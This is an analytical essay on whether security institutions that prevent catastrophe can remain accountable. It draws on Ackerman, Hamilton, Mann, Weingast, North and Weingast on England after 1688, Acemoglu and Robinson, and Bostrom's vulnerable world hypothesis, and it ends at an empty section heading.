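# Can a security institution be accountable and still strong enough to prevent catastrophe?

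## The conflict between strength and accountability

Most states have institutions that work to stop attacks before they happen, such as intelligence services, counter-terrorism police and inspectors of dangerous materials. Their officers may listen to private conversations, enter buildings, seize goods and detain people who have not yet harmed anyone. Courts, legislatures and newspapers try to limit those powers, and political writers have argued for centuries about how strict the limits can be before the institutions stop working. The argument matters more now because some technologies may let a few people kill a very large number of others.

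In this report, a guardian is an institution charged with preventing mass-casualty catastrophe, with powers to watch, search, stop or punish. A check is any arrangement that lets someone outside the guardian refuse, halt, expose, punish or end what it does. A guardian is accountable to the extent that its checks work.

Suppose a security service hears at nine in the evening that four people in a rented warehouse are growing a pathogen and plan to release it in a railway station. The informant has been right once and wrong once, and does not know the day of the release. The law forbids officers to enter without a judge's warrant, and no judge is available until nine the next morning. If the officers wait for a warrant and the release comes during the morning rush, they will have waited too long. They could break in now, and either answer for it later or hope that nobody finds out. But if the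 informant is wrong, they will have broken into a stranger's premises on a rumour, and they will find it easier to break in the next time.

### Where a check can act

The warrant in this example requires the guardian to get permission before it acts, which lawyers call ex ante authorization. A check can also apply during the operation, through a second key (a person who must agree before the operation can continue) or an observer who can halt it. Review, disclosure and punishment follow the operation and are known as ex post accountability. Other checks apply to the guardian's power as a whole rather than to a single operation. A legislature can cut the guardian's budget, dismiss its head, or add a sunset clause, which ends the guardian's powers on a set date unless the legislature renews them.

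In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), a judgment on the interception of telephone calls, the European Court of Human Rights recognized that secret surveillance may be reviewed when officials order it, while they carry it out, or after they have ended it. The Court thought it desirable to have a judge supervise surveillance because abuse in this field is "potentially so easy". It would accept another supervisory body if that body was independent of the authorities carrying out the surveillance and had enough power to exercise "effective and continuous control".

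In *In Case of Emergency*, the legal scholar Stephen Holmes (2009) uses a hospital example to argue that a check made during an action need not get in the way. His daughter lay in a coma and needed a transfusion. Two nurses, one holding the bag of blood and the other the medical chart, each read the blood type aloud, then swapped and read again. They took the time to do this, though they knew it was precious, because haste makes a fatal mix-up more likely. Holmes anticipates the objection that patients who need blood are alike, while every plot is different, so no script can be prepared in advance. He replies that the responders are alike even when the emergencies are not, because under stress people freeze, fixate on one danger, and will not admit a mistake in time to correct it. This argument is persuasive about error but less so about malice, since both nurses wanted the same thing. Requiring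 a second person's approval protects against abuse only if that person would refuse when the first wants something improper.

The oldest well-documented check on emergency power is Roman. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) describes how the Senate, in a crisis, could propose that the two consuls, Rome's chief executives, appoint a dictator. The appointing consul could not choose himself, which gave him a reason to resist unless the need was real. The dictator held vast military and police powers, but his term lasted six months at most and could not be renewed, and he depended on the Senate for money. Ackerman counts about ninety dictators in three hundred years and reports that none stayed past his term.

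Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, thinks the Roman office is unworkable today and proposes a replacement. After a terrorist attack, the executive can act alone for one week, or two if the legislature has to be summoned. A simple majority can then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months require 60 per cent of the votes, the two after that 70 per cent, and every later extension 80 per cent, so a shrinking minority can end the emergency. This process starts only after an attack. Ackerman wanted to reassure the public and prevent a second strike, and he argued that terrorism on the scale of September 2001 does not threaten the existence of Western democracies. An institution guarding against far worse attacks must do its most important work before the first strike, in ordinary times, when there is no emergency to declare and his time limits would not apply.

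### Speed, secrecy and central command

In *The Federalist 70* (1788), Alexander Hamilton defended the plan to give the United States a single president and no executive council. He argued that one man would act with more "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" than any larger number. Speed, secrecy and command by one person also help make a security institution strong, but each weakens a different check on it.

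Speed matters because the guardian has to act within the warning time, the interval between the first sign of an attack it could detect and the last moment at which the attack can be stopped. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagines a blogger who posts instructions for turning a published laboratory result into a weapon, and supposes that in a bad case the lead time would be "hours or days". The need for speed weakens authorization as a check, because someone has to write a request and someone else has to consider it. When that takes longer than the warning time, the guardian acts without permission or acts too late. Jide Nzelibe and John Yoo, two American defenders of presidential power, concluded from such cases that the benefits of executive speed and unity outweigh any that might come from the participation of Congress, a claim Holmes quotes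 in order to dispute it. One could also draw the narrower conclusion that review can take the place of permission for the first days, as in Ackerman's free week, which lets the executive move at once and makes it ask afterwards.

Secrecy also helps, because people who know that officers are listening stop talking or talk elsewhere. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this when it considered whether the police must tell people about a wiretap after it ends. Notice might defeat the purpose of an investigation that runs for years, reveal an intelligence service's methods or even identify its agents. But the court also acknowledged that someone who never learns of the surveillance has little scope to challenge it in court. Secrecy therefore weakens review and punishment most, but it also weakens the checks on the power, since legislators who vote on a budget or a renewal can weigh only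 what they know.

Political theorists have found this conflict hard to resolve because both sides of it come from democracy. The Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford, traces it to voters, since elections need information to flow freely but intelligence loses its value when information flows freely. Rahul Sagar (2007), in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, follows the political theorist Dennis Thompson in placing the conflict within the democratic process, so choosing democracy over secrecy cannot settle it. A recent essay on the Blog of the APA (2026), the site of the American Philosophical Association, describes how Polish leaders helped the United States secretly transfer prisoners, under a high NATO classification, because they regarded the American alliance as protection against Russia. The essay grants that secrecy may sometimes be necessary but asks whether necessity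 is enough to make it legitimate, since people cannot hold officials accountable for acts they don't know about.

Security institutions may also be tempted to use secrecy to hide their mistakes. Ackerman expects the first arrests after an attack to sweep up many innocent people, since a service that knew whom to arrest would have stopped the attack. The executive will want to classify the embarrassing cases. Ackerman admits that his proposal to require a larger majority for each renewal of emergency powers strengthens this temptation, because the executive needs votes from opponents who have no party loyalty to it. A rule meant to limit emergency powers can therefore make it harder to review their use later.

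Under central command, one person can order an operation and nobody else's refusal can stop it. Hamilton wanted this because he thought that colleagues who disagree impede the most important measures in the most critical emergencies. Even a council without a cabal, he argued, would bring habitual feebleness and delay. He also thought that a single executive is easier to hold accountable afterwards. When several people share a decision, each can say that the others overruled him, and the public never learns whom to blame, so a plural executive tends to "conceal faults, and destroy responsibility". The size of the proposed councils worried him too, because their six to twelve members were few enough for an artful leader to unite in a common scheme.

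That bargain depends on the public being able to watch. Hamilton praised the secrecy that a single executive makes possible and, a few pages later, relied on the "jealousy and watchfulness of the people" to keep that executive honest. Secrecy and public scrutiny can coexist for a president whose acts mostly become known, but an agency whose operations stay classified for decades needs some substitute for the public, such as a cleared judge or a legislative committee. Speed and secrecy together damage accountability more than one would guess from considering each alone, because speed moves the check from before the action to after it, and secrecy then weakens that later check.

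### The two errors

A guardian can fail by missing a catastrophe it could have stopped. It can also fail by abusing its power, when its officers or their masters use that power against people or for purposes that its task does not justify. Adrian Vermeule's *Precautionary Constitutionalism* lists the political risks that constitution-writers have feared, including self-dealing by officials, dictatorship and the oppression of a minority by a majority. An honest false alarm is different from abuse. If officers break into the warehouse in good faith and find a brewery, the state can apologize and pay for the door, and Ackerman would have it fully compensate even people it detained in an emergency. The worse danger is that officers learn to enter on any rumour, or on none, and that a government learns to misuse them.

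Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would compare the expected harm of waiting to enter the warehouse with the harm of entering without authorization, which is small on a single night. Suppose the plot has a one in 100 chance of being real, a real plot has a one in ten chance of succeeding overnight, and success would kill 100,000 people. Multiplying these numbers gives 100 expected deaths from waiting. This method works well for road safety, where accidents are frequent enough to supply the probabilities and a society can notice and change a bad policy. For the warehouse, nobody has a record of past cases from which to estimate the chance that the plot is real, and the worst outcome of either error may remove the chance to correct it.

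A catastrophe that a security institution fails to prevent is irreversible because the dead cannot be brought back, and at the extreme the society that might have learned from the mistake is destroyed or ruined. Bostrom counts civilization as devastated if at least 15 per cent of the world's population dies, or if global output falls by more than half for over a decade. Abuse can also be permanent, because a ruler who controls the institution can use it against the judges, reporters and opponents who would have exposed him. Vermeule (2013), in *Constitutional Rulemaking Without a Style*, restates the traditional worry that abuses will, in the extreme, "immunize themselves from correction". Bostrom has the same fear about a world government. If a pernicious ideology captured it, there might be no rival state left to show that people could live better.

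A rule against ever risking an irreversible loss does not help when both choices risk one, because it forbids the officers to wait and also forbids them to go in. Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, criticizes cautious constitution-writing on similar grounds. According to Harvard Law School's summary of his book, precautions against official abuse can create or worsen the risks they target, and drafters should weigh all the risks together. He denies that caution against abuse is needed to offset a known bias, because he thinks biases and distortions appear on all sides. The legal scholar Jonathan Turley, in *A Fox in the Hedges*, is highly sceptical, particularly of the suggestion that limits on a president might provoke presidential abuses, a possibility that Vermeule calls remote. Vermeule is right that a rule that covers only one of the errors is no guide. But weighing the risks requires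 deciding how much each should count, and for events that have happened once or never, people decide this largely by temperament. An analyst should also count the value of keeping options open, though that value is a guess as well.

The remaining task is to look for arrangements that make one error less likely without making the other more likely. Whether any exist depends on what people mean by a strong institution.

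### Two meanings of "weak"

People may call a state weak because it has few officers, poor records and no laboratories, or because its leaders cannot do much without others' agreement. The sociologist Michael Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguishes despotic from infrastructural power. Despotic power is the range of actions that a state's elite can take "without routine, institutionalised negotiation with civil society groups". Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to penetrate civil society and carry out its decisions across its whole territory. Mann's example of a despotic ruler is the Red Queen, who can have anyone beheaded on a whim if the person is at hand. Historical emperors likewise faced almost no legal limits but had trouble reaching anybody out of sight. A modern democracy can tax income at source and find most of its residents within a day, but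 its leaders cannot lawfully kill an opponent.

Since the two powers can vary independently, Mann derives four types of state from them:

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic: capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial: Rome, Persia | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

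The same distinction applies to a security institution. Infrastructural power allows it to find the warehouse, through informants, sensors and people who can recognize a fermenter, and to get a team there within an hour. Despotic power allows it to enter without a warrant. An agency may have plenty of one and little of the other. A secret police force that can arrest anyone may still fail to notice the plot, while a well-equipped service may notice it within minutes but need a judge's approval to go in.

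Strength and accountability are therefore hard to reconcile only if infrastructural power requires despotic power. If it does not, the state can build the laboratories, hire the officers and keep every check. Mann gives some reason to think it does not. He suggests that Germany and the Soviet Union probably lost some infrastructural power in exchange for their despotic powers, and that neither mobilized its society in the Second World War as fully as "despotically weak" Britain did. But he makes the point in a parenthesis and without figures, and mobilizing a willing population for war is a different task from finding four people who are hiding. Consent helps a state that needs millions of people to cooperate, but it may be less useful against a few who never will.

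Mann himself qualifies the claim that infrastructural and despotic power are independent. He argues that the further a state can reach into society, the more binding rules it makes and the more likely it is to hold despotic power over individuals and marginal groups, even where the powerful can still resist it. Sidney Tarrow (2018), in *Mann, war, and cyberspace*, goes further and argues that infrastructural power can be used for despotic ends in wartime. The political scientist Barry Weingast describes a general dilemma in which a government strong enough to protect rights is also strong enough to violate them. An institution's capacity may therefore depend on acting without consent, because permission would come too slowly or asking for it would reveal a secret. Capacity built with consent may also later serve someone who no longer seeks it.

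One answer is that preventing catastrophe may require strong surveillance and powers of interception far beyond what free societies now accept. The best-known source of this view is Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, that at some level of technology civilization will almost certainly be devastated unless policing and global governance become far stronger, though he does not judge whether the dangers of such a system outweigh its benefits. The other answer is that slower institutions with checks on their power are enough, and may even be better at prevention, because rules and second opinions catch mistakes. Ackerman defends a version of this view for attacks that a state can survive, and Holmes extends it to the threat of a nuclear weapon in terrorist hands.

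## England after 1688: whether limits on the crown strengthened the state

Weingast's dilemma can hurt the economy, because people save and invest less when they expect a strong government to take their wealth. In *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, Weingast (1995) treated this as a problem of commitment, in which the state has to bind itself in a way its citizens believe. He proposed a solution called market-preserving federalism. Local governments hold most of the authority over the economy and compete for people and capital, so a town that confiscates wealth loses its merchants to the next one. He used the idea to explain how markets grew in England and the United States.

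Competition of this kind does little to discipline a guardian, because a family that moves to another county gets a different tax collector but remains exposed to the same epidemic. Citizens who cannot leave must find a way to resist together, a problem Weingast took up two years later.

### Why rulers get away with abuse

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, modelled the defence of rights as a game between a sovereign and two groups of citizens. The sovereign first chooses whether to respect or violate the citizens' rights. The groups then decide at the same time whether to resist or acquiesce. Resistance is costly, and it succeeds only if both groups resist, because the sovereign needs the support of only one to stay in power.

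Some invented payoffs show why abuse often succeeds. Suppose that when the sovereign respects everyone's rights he gets 5 and each group gets 10. He can take 4 from group A. Resisting costs a group 1 whether or not it works. If both groups resist, the sovereign falls and gets nothing, and A keeps its property. After he has moved against A, the payoffs to the sovereign, A and B, in that order, are:

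| | B acquiesces | B resists |
|---|---|---|
| **A acquiesces** | 9, 6, 10 | 9, 6, 9 |
| **A resists** | 9, 5, 10 | 0, 9, 9 |

B does better by acquiescing, whatever A does, since it gets 10 instead of 9. A can foresee this, and resisting alone would leave A with 5 instead of 6, so A acquiesces too. The sovereign gets 9 instead of 5 without having to bribe B.

If he takes 4 from both groups, each prefers to resist when the other resists (9 against 6) and to give in when the other gives in (6 against 5). Either outcome can last. The groups now have a coordination problem, because each has to guess what the other will tolerate.

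Repetition gives B a reason to help A even when B is safe for the moment. Suppose the game is played every year, and that if B ever abandons A, neither will help the other again and the sovereign will take 4 from each of them in every later year. Abandoning A would then save B 1 now but lose it 4 every year afterward. If a payoff next year is worth a fraction d of the same payoff today, B should resist when 4d/(1 − d) is at least 1, or when d is at least one fifth. Even a fairly short-sighted group will defend its rival on these terms. A sovereign who expects this will leave A alone out of self-interest. Weingast calls limits self-enforcing when officials have an interest in respecting them.

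The arrangement works only if A and B agree on what counts as a violation. If B thinks A's taxes were lawful, or that A deserved its punishment, B will not come to A's defense and will not feel that it has broken a promise. Groups that differ in wealth, religion or history rarely agree on the ruler's limits by themselves. A written constitution can help by setting those limits in advance, so that everyone recognizes a violation at the same time.

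### What Parliament gained

English politics in the 1680s came close to this game. The Whigs wanted to limit the crown, and the Tories mostly supported it. North and Weingast (1989) describe in *Constitutions and Commitment* how the crown issued new charters to the boroughs that elected members of Parliament, to shut out the Whigs. Only one of the 104 members elected by the rechartered boroughs in the mid-1680s was a Whig. Between 1686 and 1688, King James II turned on his own supporters as well, and the two parties joined to replace him with William of Orange and his wife Mary in the Glorious Revolution. The new settlement set out the conduct for which Parliament might remove a king again.

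Under the earlier Stuart kings, lending to the crown had been risky and often compulsory. In 1617 James I raised about £96,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. He paid the first year's interest, then refused to return the principal and demanded repeated renewals. The lenders did not get their money back until 1628. In 1640 the government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London for safety. In 1672 the crown stopped payment on more than a million pounds of debt. Judges were little help to creditors because the king could and did dismiss those who ruled against him.

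After 1688 the king could raise new taxes only through Parliament, which also gained the right to audit his spending. He could no longer dismiss judges at his pleasure or make law by proclamation. In return Parliament agreed to vote him an adequate revenue, which removed his main motive for confiscation. North and Weingast argue that Parliament did not repeat the king's abuses because any group seeking a private favour now needed the consent of the crown as well as Parliament, and had to reckon with independent courts. In 1641 Parliament had also destroyed the central machinery for enforcing royal regulations, and many interests would have opposed rebuilding it.

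Lenders had several reasons to trust this arrangement. The crown could not change the terms of a loan without Parliament, where property owners sat. Parliament earmarked specific taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. From 1694 the new Bank of England managed the government's loans. If the king had stopped paying interest on an old loan, the Bank would have had to stop payment at once, making it hard for him to spend the money from a new one.

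The figures that North and Weingast collected show how far borrowing grew:

| Year | Spending (£ million) | Debt (£ million) | Interest on a long-term loan of about that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1688 | 1.8 | 1.0 | no such loans |
| 1695 | 6.2 | 8.4 | 8 to 14% (1694) |
| 1697 | 7.9 | 16.7 | 6.3% |
| 1720 | 6.0 | 54.0 | 5% (1721) |
| 1740 | 6.2 | 47.4 | 3% (1739) |

In nine years the debt rose from 2 to 3 per cent of national product to about 40 per cent, and by 1720 it roughly equalled a year's product. The government spent most of the money on wars with France, which North and Weingast believe England could not have won without the borrowing. William could raise much less money on his own authority than James had, but he had far more to spend. In Mann's terms, the crown lost despotic power and the state gained infrastructural power.

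### What the critics left standing

Economic historians have disputed almost every part of this account. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (Cox 2012) sets out and then answers Gregory Clark's objection about private property. If property was insecure before 1688, investors should have demanded a higher return for the risk, and that return should have fallen once the risk did. Clark tracked returns on land, houses, tithes and other assets owned by charities between 1540 and 1837 and found no such fall. The obvious reading is that ordinary English property had been fairly safe all along.

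Interest on government debt is a more direct test, and its timing fits poorly with North and Weingast's argument. Sussman and Yafeh, in a reply also titled *Constitutions and Commitment*, found that the risk premium on British debt stayed high and even increased in the decades after the Revolution. The risk premium is the extra interest lenders demand for the risk of not being repaid, so it should have been the first thing to fall. Britain did not match the best continental rates until about 1730. Some of the long decline in rates may also have had little to do with Parliament. Sussman, in *The Financial Development of London in the 17th Century Revisited*, used the accounts of the city's government to show that the rates it paid fell by 3.5 percentage points over the seventeenth century, mostly in step with rates in Amsterdam.

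Lenders also seem to have cared who controlled Parliament. David Stasavage, comparing England with France, argues that the government's credibility as a borrower after 1688 rose and fell with party control of the two houses. *What We Can Learn from the Early History of Sovereign Debt* (2015) mentions a related suggestion from other scholars, that states gained access to credit through institutions favouring a merchant oligarchy. On this view, lenders' trust depended less on the rule of law than on whether people like themselves ran Parliament. This matters for security institutions because the people they wrongly watch or detain seldom hold the veto.

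Cox accepts much of the criticism and defends a narrower version of the thesis. He thinks the Stuarts were mainly trying to free themselves from Parliament, and that they threatened private property chiefly where it got in the way. The improvement should therefore appear in dealings between the crown and Parliament. Charities' land was a low priority for a predatory king. The right to build a road or improve a river was more vulnerable, because an investor had to buy it from the crown or Parliament, and the seller might later grant a rival the same right. Average investment in roads and rivers more than doubled, from £5,000 in 1660 to 1688 to £11,600 in 1689 to 1749.

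Parliament began granting most taxes for short periods instead of for the king's lifetime. Cox considers this the most important reform, though North and Weingast do not mention it. William received the customs duties for two successive periods of six months, then for one year, four years and five years. These grants worked as sunset clauses, giving Parliament regular occasions to bargain. Cox measures Parliament's leverage as T(1 + r)^(−n)/(P + T), where T is the annual revenue that Parliament could end in n years, P is the king's permanent revenue, and r is the rate at which he discounts the future. William had about £2.9 million a year, of which £2.2 million was not permanent. With n at one year and r at 10 per cent, the result is 69 per cent. The figure for James II was 7 per cent.

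Parliament also gained a veto over new borrowing, which William conceded only in 1693, when he was desperate for money to fight France. Cox looks at how much the crown borrowed and collected in taxes. Long-term debt rose from zero before 1693 to £29.6 million in 1715. Annual tax receipts were double their 1665–1685 average by 1695 and triple it by 1700. He considers these amounts a better test than interest rates, because a lender who distrusts a king will usually refuse him or lend less rather than charge a higher rate, which would make default more tempting.

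War explains some of the growth in borrowing, but probably not all of it. Loans that Parliament authorized came to about 5 per cent of the crown's annual income under James II and 75 per cent in the first years of William and Mary. The figure was still 46 per cent in 1699 and 1700, after the war had ended. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a king who had to ask Parliament for money, repeatedly and on its terms, could raise much more of it. The broader claims, that 1688 made everyone's property safe or quickly gave England cheap credit, look weak. England is also only one case, and North and Weingast themselves concede that English common law might plausibly have forced responsible government on the Stuarts eventually.

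### The narrow corridor

In their 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson generalize the English pattern. They call a capable state that an organized society holds in check a "shackled Leviathan," after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. The corridor is the range of balances between state and society in which such a state can persist. Inside it, the two compete, and each grows stronger because the other does. Outside it, either society is too weak to restrain the state, which becomes despotic, or the state is too weak relative to society to keep order or provide many services.

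Acemoglu and Robinson (2022) model this idea in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*. The elite that controls the state builds state capacity, s, and society builds its own capacity to organize, x, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The two sides contest power, and the elite wins if s is at least as large as x plus a random shock. Extra capacity raises a side's chance of winning at the rate h(s − x), where h is the probability density of the shock. The model assumes that h is largest at zero, so extra capacity helps most when the sides are evenly matched. Each side invests until the cost of one more unit equals that benefit. Capacity decays without upkeep, and each unit costs more to rebuild once a side has fallen below a threshold.

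Three outcomes follow from these assumptions:

- From a balanced start, both sides keep investing until x and s reach 1. This is the inclusive state, the model's version of the shackled Leviathan.
- If the elite starts well ahead, society gives up and x falls to 0. The elite then has nobody to compete with and stops investing before s reaches 1, so the despotic state is less capable than the inclusive one.
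- If society starts well ahead, s falls to 0 and the state remains weak.

War can have opposite effects on different states. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that war with the Habsburgs pushed the Swiss cantons together into the corridor, while the Thirty Years War pushed Prussia out of it and towards despotism. Prussia's ruler used the emergency to collect taxes without the consent of the representative Estates, and he never gave the power back. In Montenegro, continual war with the Ottomans was not enough to make the clans accept a state. Prussia is an unwelcome precedent for anyone designing a security institution, because a threat that calls for a stronger institution may also upset the balance that kept it accountable.

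The model's results depend on its assumptions, which limits how much they prove. Balance produces the strongest state largely because the model assumes that effort yields the most when state and society are equally matched. The model also represents society as one player with one aim, whereas the difficulty in Weingast's game was that A and B would not act together. When Acemoglu and Robinson let the players look ahead, the three outcomes remain only if the players are impatient enough. If they are patient enough, every starting point leads to the inclusive state, not only those inside the corridor.

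The historical evidence is also thin. Acemoglu and Robinson find it "plausible to believe" that Prussia began in or near the corridor, but they have no measure of its position apart from the history they want to explain. Their comparison of tax revenues depends on a long extrapolation. Prussia collected about 5 per cent of national income in 1860, and the Swiss central government about 1.8 per cent. They estimate the Swiss total at roughly 10 per cent by adding cantonal taxes, but they found no cantonal figures from the period and relied partly on data for 1965 and 2018. Samuel Huntington and Francis Fukuyama have defended the opposite sequence, in which powerful leaders build the state first and democracy comes later, and three European cases are not enough to settle the disagreement.

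### When one failure is final

English lenders could learn from experience whether the government paid on time. Each punctual payment made the next loan a little cheaper, and it took about forty years for interest rates to fall from 14 per cent in 1693 to 3 per cent in the 1730s. The public might learn in the same way whether a security service abuses its powers, but only if it hears about the abuses. It cannot learn by trial and error whether the service can stop an attack that would kill millions, and many years without an attack may mean either that the service is good or that nobody has tried.

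Finality also weakens the incentives in Weingast's game. With the payoffs above, group B defends group A only if next year counts for at least a fifth as much as this year. If B thinks there is only a one in ten chance of a next year, it has no selfish reason to resist. The threat of losing office also means little to a ruler who expects to be destroyed anyway. North and Weingast noticed this in early modern kings, who tended to break their promises in major wars. When survival was at stake, the money they could seize at once mattered more than their future credit.

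North and Weingast concluded that institutions are most useful where reputation fails, since a rule that binds the ruler still holds when he has stopped caring about his reputation. This is a strong argument for limiting a guardian before the crisis. But the English limits worked at the pace of parliamentary sessions. William resisted a parliamentary veto on debt for about four years, which left him short of funds. If the officers outside the warehouse have until morning, a check that depends on a long negotiation will either come too late or have no effect on what they do.

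Parliament faced a similar difficulty, and its solution may be easier to apply elsewhere than the rest of the settlement. As Cox explains, cutting off the king's money with troops in the field risked losing the war, so everyone knew Parliament would hesitate. It gradually learned to force out the minister responsible instead. A legislature could similarly dismiss a guardian's head for an abuse while the officers and laboratories keep working. This requires the legislature to find out about the abuse, which is harder with a secret operation than it was with the customs revenue. Dismissal also does nothing for the people the guardian failed to protect.

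The comparison with England fits least well on the army. North and Weingast think the Stuarts' opponents would probably have lost if the crown had had a standing army. The Bill of Rights of 1689 then made it illegal to keep one in peacetime without Parliament's consent. Cox values this rule as an early warning, because a king who wanted to use force would have to break the law first, which would give his opponents time to organize. A guardian, however, needs trained officers and the means to watch people from its first day, so the public cannot withhold these until it has learned to trust the guardian. The English settlement is also hard to copy. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014) reports that reformers spent twenty years trying to establish the rule of law in poor countries and in countries changing their political systems, mostly without success, and that a legal order between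 states is still hard to build.

Public trust may help a security institution detect threats, but less reliably than it helps a state raise money. Acemoglu and Robinson note that people's willingness to pay taxes may depend on whether they see the state as legitimate, and their willingness to report a suspicious purchase or a frightening neighbour could depend on the same thing. Such reports matter because police can otherwise follow up only what they find for themselves. But tax revenue comes from millions of people, so the state can do without a few refusals. The only people who know about a plot may be five or six people who all want it to succeed, and public goodwill is of little use if nobody outside the group has seen anything.

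Trust probably matters most where a security service is most tempted to do without it. Suppose a service harasses group A with the approval of group B, as the sovereign does in Weingast's game. B has no complaint, so the service's budget is safe. But if a few members of A form the next plot, the people most likely to notice are their relatives and neighbours, who now have good reason to avoid the police. The service would be less able to detect the plot, even though no court or legislature had limited its powers. The English evidence does not test this, because it concerns lenders, who had money to offer the crown but knew very little about conspiracies.

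## Bostrom's argument for universal surveillance

When nobody outside a plot has noticed it, the state has to find it without help, and the surest way to find every plot is to watch everyone. Bostrom examined what universal surveillance would look like and when a society might need it. He thinks some possible inventions would leave civilization with a choice between near-total surveillance and ruin, but he does not claim to know that anyone will ever make one.

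### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom regards this as an open question, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

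His main example is a world with "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In Bostrom's imagined world, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he could hardly persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why. If the American government closed every physics department, the dismissed physicists would try to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would discover the method independently. After a few cities had been destroyed, the government might confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes, pay informers and execute people on the spot for possessing the materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic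 one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb.

The easy bomb is so dangerous partly because of how the world is governed. Bostrom calls the present order the "semi-anarchic default condition". States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose. No institution reliably solves problems between states when their vital interests are at stake. Human motives vary so widely that a few people would act to destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. He calls these people the "apocalyptic residual" and expects them to include ideologues, extortionists, people with delusions and people who just want to see what would happen.

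A technology creates what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability if it is so destructive and so easy to use that, under these conditions, the apocalyptic residual is extremely likely to devastate civilization. Ease of use and destructiveness can substitute for each other. A hydrogen bomb that anyone could make at the kitchen sink in an afternoon would qualify, because hundreds of people would each destroy a city without coordinating. A small nuclear device that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build might not, since most cities would probably escape. An equally hard-to-make pathogen that kills billions from a single release would also qualify, because one successful group would be enough.

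Bostrom also describes dangers that do not depend on anyone wanting mass destruction. A weapon might give states a strong incentive to strike first (Type-2a). Millions of people might each do a little damage that adds up to disaster, as in a much worse version of global warming (Type-2b). Or scientists might cause a catastrophe by accident (Type-0), as they might have done if they had miscalculated whether the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They did miscalculate the yield of an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, which was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6. Watching private individuals does little about most of these dangers, and it could make war between states worse, because governments that control their people well can also conscript and tax them more effectively. The case for universal surveillance therefore depends on mass destruction becoming easy.

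### Why milder measures might not be enough

Bostrom rejects the most direct response, a general halt to technological development, because inventive activity would have to stop almost everywhere, which would itself be a catastrophe. He favours slowing dangerous lines of research and speeding up protective ones. For instance, he would discourage work on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power is not worth easier access to bomb material. But this approach only delays the danger if attack is still easier than defence once both the dangerous and the protective technologies are mature.

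Deterrence works on people who mind being caught, and some members of the apocalyptic residual do not. Restricting materials works when the dangerous ingredient is scarce, like plutonium, but not when it is already in every house. Secrecy fails for the same reasons Szilard failed in the example. Each of these measures could handle some threats, but none would cover every invention that might turn up. A later section covers controls on biological supplies.

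Bostrom also doesn't expect much from making people less destructive. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk of devastation from a Type-1 technology by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether it would take one such person, a hundred or a hundred thousand to devastate civilization with a future weapon, and he treats each tenfold step as about equally likely. Halving the residual shrinks it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of a step. If the uncertainty covers six steps, this lowers the chance of devastation by 0.3/6, or 5 percentage points, and if it covers three steps, by 10 points. The estimate depends on the assumption that the steps are equally likely, but it explains why he puts so much weight on stopping the people who remain.

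### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what that might take, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could watch every inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and which objects are nearby. When the software detects suspicious activity, it relays the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a vast office complex staffed day and night. A "freedom officer" there can ask the wearer to explain or to provide a better view, or can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, which includes most indoor spaces and vehicles. Bostrom chose the tag's Orwellian name as a reminder of the full range of possible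 uses of such a system.

He gives the system some protections. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hold back faces and names until investigators need them. Other software and human supervisors monitor everything the officers do. In a note, he suggests that the system could also send anonymized footage to 100 random citizens and pass it to the authorities only if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation.

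The citizens' vote would make it harder for an officer with a grudge to start an investigation alone, but how well it protects innocent people depends heavily on how suspicious the citizens are. If each viewer wrongly suspects an innocent person 5 per cent of the time, and they judge independently, about 3 per cent of innocent clips get ten votes. If each is wrong 10 per cent of the time, about 55 per cent do. Viewers who share a prejudice against some minority would easily reach ten votes against its members. As with group B in Weingast's game, the people asked to protect a minority may not mind what happens to it. Bostrom also does not say who would appoint the supervisors or how anyone could dismiss them.

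Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell in future to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP, though he does not say which measure of GDP he uses. For 8.2 billion people, the total would be $1.15 trillion a year. That is about 1 per cent of current world GDP at market exchange rates, which is close to $115 trillion, and roughly 0.6 per cent at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. Bostrom expects that savings on police, courts and prisons could more than repay the cost. Money is probably not the main obstacle on either measure, provided that the tags and the people watching the feeds really can be that cheap.

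### How reliable the system would have to be

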